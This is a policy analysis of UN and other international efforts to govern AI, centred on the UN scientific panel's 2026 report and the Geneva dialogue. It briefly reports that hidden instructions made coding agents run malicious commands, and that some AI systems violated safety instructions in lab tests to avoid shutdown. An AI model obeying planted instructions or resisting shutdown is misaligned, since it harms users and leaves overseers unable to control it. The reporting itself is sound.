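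The negotiators noted in the preamble that further instruments may supplement the treaty on specific issues, and the explanatory report suggests separate protocols for major changes. Governments used this method for climate change, where the 1992 framework convention contained few firm targets and the Kyoto Protocol added some in 1997. A protocol on frontier AI could set common thresholds or require independent testing. It would bind only the countries that ratified it, so the Council of Europe would have to persuade the countries where frontier developers are based to join. So far, fewer than three member states have ratified the existing treaty, which is much less demanding than such a protocol would be.

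## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

The United Nations' 193 members, which include nearly every country, have created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it. By contrast, most governments did not attend the Bletchley summit, and China and India took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty. Neither the UN panel nor the dialogue can make rules or test models. Both started on time, but governments agreed on little about severe risks at their first meeting, in July 2026, and by November they were openly divided over the UN's role.

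### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

The UN General Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, can create UN bodies, but its resolutions on subjects such as AI are only recommendations to governments. It adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024 and another on 1 July, both without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI that supports development. China led the second, on helping poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI, and each country accepted the other's text.

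That September the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation attached to the broader Pact for the Future. In the compact, governments decided to create the panel and the dialogue. They also promised to promote AI literacy and asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, for ways to finance training and infrastructure in poorer countries through voluntary contributions.

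The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023, according to Minkara. The same body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, were not represented in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

Governments spent the first eight months of 2025 negotiating the details. They disagreed about how independent the panel should be of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August. Its terms, set out in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*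 (2025), are closer to what the richer countries wanted.

| | Scientific panel | Global dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, plus shorter briefs | Discuss cooperation and share good practice |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, who do not represent their governments | All governments, with companies, researchers and civil society groups |
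| Duration | Three-year terms, to February 2029 | Up to two days a year |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country | The same balance, with new co-chairs each year |
| Main limit | Its reports may not prescribe policy | Its yearly product is a summary by the co-chairs |

The secretary-general nominates the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly provided no new money, so the panel and the dialogue depend on existing UN staff and voluntary donations. The Assembly will review the compact in the session that begins in September 2027 and may then decide whether to continue them. So far it has scheduled only two dialogues, the one in Geneva and another in New York in 2027.

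Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. Negotiators wrote this limit into the draft resolution in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel thinks the limit also excludes military uses of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, so it considers those dangers only where terrorists or other private groups are involved.

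Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Geneva dialogue, but the governments there had no mandate to discuss them. Governments discuss military AI in other forums. Since 2017, experts from countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, considers military AI more broadly. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI in 2023.

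### The vote on the panel's members

The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass but objected when the Assembly was appointing the panel. It asked for a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote, according to the United Nations.

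Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel despite the American objection. It also has two members from China and two from Germany. The International AI Safety Report's panel, however, has no American nominee. The UN's method makes it harder for a government to withdraw its country's expertise, though a government can still ignore what the experts write.

The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

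### What the panel reported in July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The report covers seven areas.

| Area | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months |
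| Science, health, education and farming | In a Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice but worse in a later test |
| The economy | Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs fell by about 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Hidden instructions made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
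| Human rights, information and democracy | Further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images made into sexual deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

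The panel found that AI was improving quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures run to May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

The panel's figures on concentration probably matter more to most UN members. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and all other countries share 10%. American institutions produced 59 of the notable models released in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

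This dependence has practical dangers. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A health ministry in such a country can easily obtain a model but may have nobody who can test it in its patients' languages.

On severe risks, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Governments mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance about safety depends largely on the companies' goodwill. The panel was less certain about biological weapons. It said AI was gradually lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk was poorly understood.

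### Why it made no recommendations

The General Assembly had asked for reports that were "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel had little choice but to avoid policy advice. Bengio also defended this rule on its merits, saying at the launch that such advice would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to supply evidence, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Under this arrangement, the scientists describe the situation and governments decide in the dialogue how to respond.

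A day after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before release. Another recalled that early reports on climate science had also only described the problem and had not led governments to act. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He said scientists could still give advice elsewhere, as he and Ressa both do.

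The separation is sensible, but the panel did not keep to it completely. It wrote that legal incentives for companies to build safer systems "are needed". It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Sceptics in Washington can easily criticise a UN panel for favouring a larger role for the UN.

### Is the panel independent?

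The main published criticism came a week after the launch. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent of governments or industry. They say that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. (Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed it.)

Some of their complaints are about funding and conflicts of interest. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came originally from technology. It does not say how much each gave or on what terms. The members' declarations of interest are not public, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The panel's secretariat is in a UN office with its own policy agenda.

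Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handles evidence and disagreement. The panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests, yet much of its evidence on what AI can do comes from developers or groups close to them. Its mandate includes documenting disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and does not show where members differed. Ressa's account of the drafting supports this second objection: she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since everything in it had to be acceptable to 40 people. Governments therefore cannot tell how many members thought a particular danger was much worse than the text suggests.

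The panel does not seem to have replied publicly, but its report contains part of an answer. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and they had full discretion over the report's content. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These rules deal reasonably well with pressure from states but do much less about industry, because readers cannot learn from a promise to refuse instructions whether a member owns shares in an AI company.

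Publishing the declarations and the size of each donation would take little effort, and the resolution already says that donations should be public. The complaint that the panel neglects present harms in favor of catastrophic risk is weaker, because most of its seven areas deal with present uses and harms. The panel's speed may be a bigger problem. CFR points out that older scientific panels work in slower cycles, which gives them time for extensive outside review. The AI panel had six weeks to write its report and put off wider consultation with outside experts until later reports.

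### The first dialogue in Geneva

The dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the co-chairs' figures of 163 country delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments took part than in any of the AI summits.

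The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The respondents are not a representative sample, but the result fits what governments had signed in Paris and New Delhi.

The two priorities also overlap. A country that trains its own specialists to test models in local languages both builds capacity and makes AI safer. The priorities conflict when money is short, or when a government fears that safety rules will delay its access to useful systems.

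The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets out:

- AI has great promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access, and should weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
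- Governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

It would be hard for a government to object to any of the four points of convergence. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes, but none of the points deals with how to test frontier models or when to withhold them. Guterres had asked for "red lines", uses of AI that governments would rule out, as one of his four priorities, according to IISD. Civil society groups wanted the summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*). The points of convergence include no red lines, funding amounts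 or deadlines.

The summary is also the co-chairs' own account of the discussion. Governments did not negotiate it line by line, so they could disagree with a point without having to block it. The word "convergence" is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than even a summit declaration.

At a discussion in February, some diplomats said the first meeting was meant to build trust and a shared understanding, but that its credibility would depend on concrete results, "even if incremental", according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). The dialogue brought governments together but has not yet produced those results. Participants at a follow-up meeting asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda, and for specific commitments that governments could work on before 2027 (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI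 Governance* (2026)).

### American, European and Chinese positions

The United States took part in Geneva at a low level, sending Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Her remarks were milder than the US vote against the panel five months earlier, but gave no sign that Washington wanted the UN to do more.

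The European Union supports the panel. EU representative Roberto Viola stressed the need for credible, independent science and warned governments against a race to the bottom. The EU already has binding AI rules, so it has an interest in other countries accepting the evidence behind those rules.

China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. According to Mills, in October 2026 it published a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. China gives up little by taking this position, since the UN bodies cannot bind it, and the position appeals to governments that feel excluded elsewhere. China is also building its own AI organisation.

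### The General Assembly's vote in November

The autumn session of the General Assembly has produced one notable result on AI so far. In late November the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions.

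The Russian draft resolution supports the work of the panel and the dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It excludes military AI and says that human rights must be protected throughout the life of AI systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations.

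The EU supports the panel but opposed a resolution in support of it. The resolution's sponsors and rhetoric probably explain much of this, along with a reluctance to reopen terms that governments had settled by consensus in 2025. The vote doesn't mean that 57 countries want to abolish the two bodies, but it shows that governments can no longer count on consensus when the UN takes up AI, even for a text with little new in it. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

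### China's organisation and Pax Silica

Two new groups outside the UN offer governments more practical benefits. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later in Shanghai, where the organization is expected to have its headquarters, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals.

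| | UN dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | General Assembly | China | United States |
| Members | Open to all 193 UN members | 29 signatories | 24 signatories, including the EU |
| Purpose | Discuss how to govern AI | Help countries develop and use AI | Secure the supply chain for AI |
| What members must do | Nothing; they may attend | No clear commitments so far | Nothing; the declaration is non-binding |

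Experts at a Brookings discussion in July saw few commitments in the Chinese organisation beyond the usual membership obligations to pay contributions and take part in decisions. Some thought the organisation was mainly for show. The signatories were mostly large emerging economies, with no Western countries and few African ones. The experts also thought Chinese companies had so far done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than the Chinese government had through diplomacy.

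Pax Silica places few legal obligations on its members, but it has some funding. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first is a system for tracking and speeding up shipments, to be tested with Panama's ports and customs. Ten partners joined in June, including Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan and the EU. The United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favour of AI-led growth. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models after the controls on Fable 5. Some experts complained that Pax Silica had no public plan.

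Neither group has a scientific panel or claims to set global safety rules, so on paper they leave ample room for the UN's work. Governments can also take part in more than one of these efforts. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the dialogue in Geneva.

They compete with the UN more directly on capacity, which governments ranked first. China can offer models and technical help, and the United States can offer chips and access to the most capable systems. The UN has little to give, and Guterres's global fund is still a proposal. A finance minister with a small staff may reasonably spend more time on whichever group can provide a data centre. If countries then divide into an American and a Chinese camp, as several experts at Brookings feared, the UN would have more trouble getting agreement on anything, including safety. One of those experts thought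 the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the existing bodies.

### The plan for New York in May 2027

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will co-chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The panel will present its next annual report there. It also plans shorter briefs, including one on whether governance instruments work, a question on which it found limited evidence.

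The New York dialogue will be harder than the Geneva one because governments will have to agree on something. Under Resolution 79/325, the new co-chairs are to hold consultations between governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which would contribute to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. A text that repeats the four points from Geneva would satisfy the resolution, but a more useful one might ask governments to support independent testing, which would serve both those that want capacity and those that want safety. The United States and China would have to accept such a text, or at least let it pass, and the companies whose models most need testing could still refuse to be tested.
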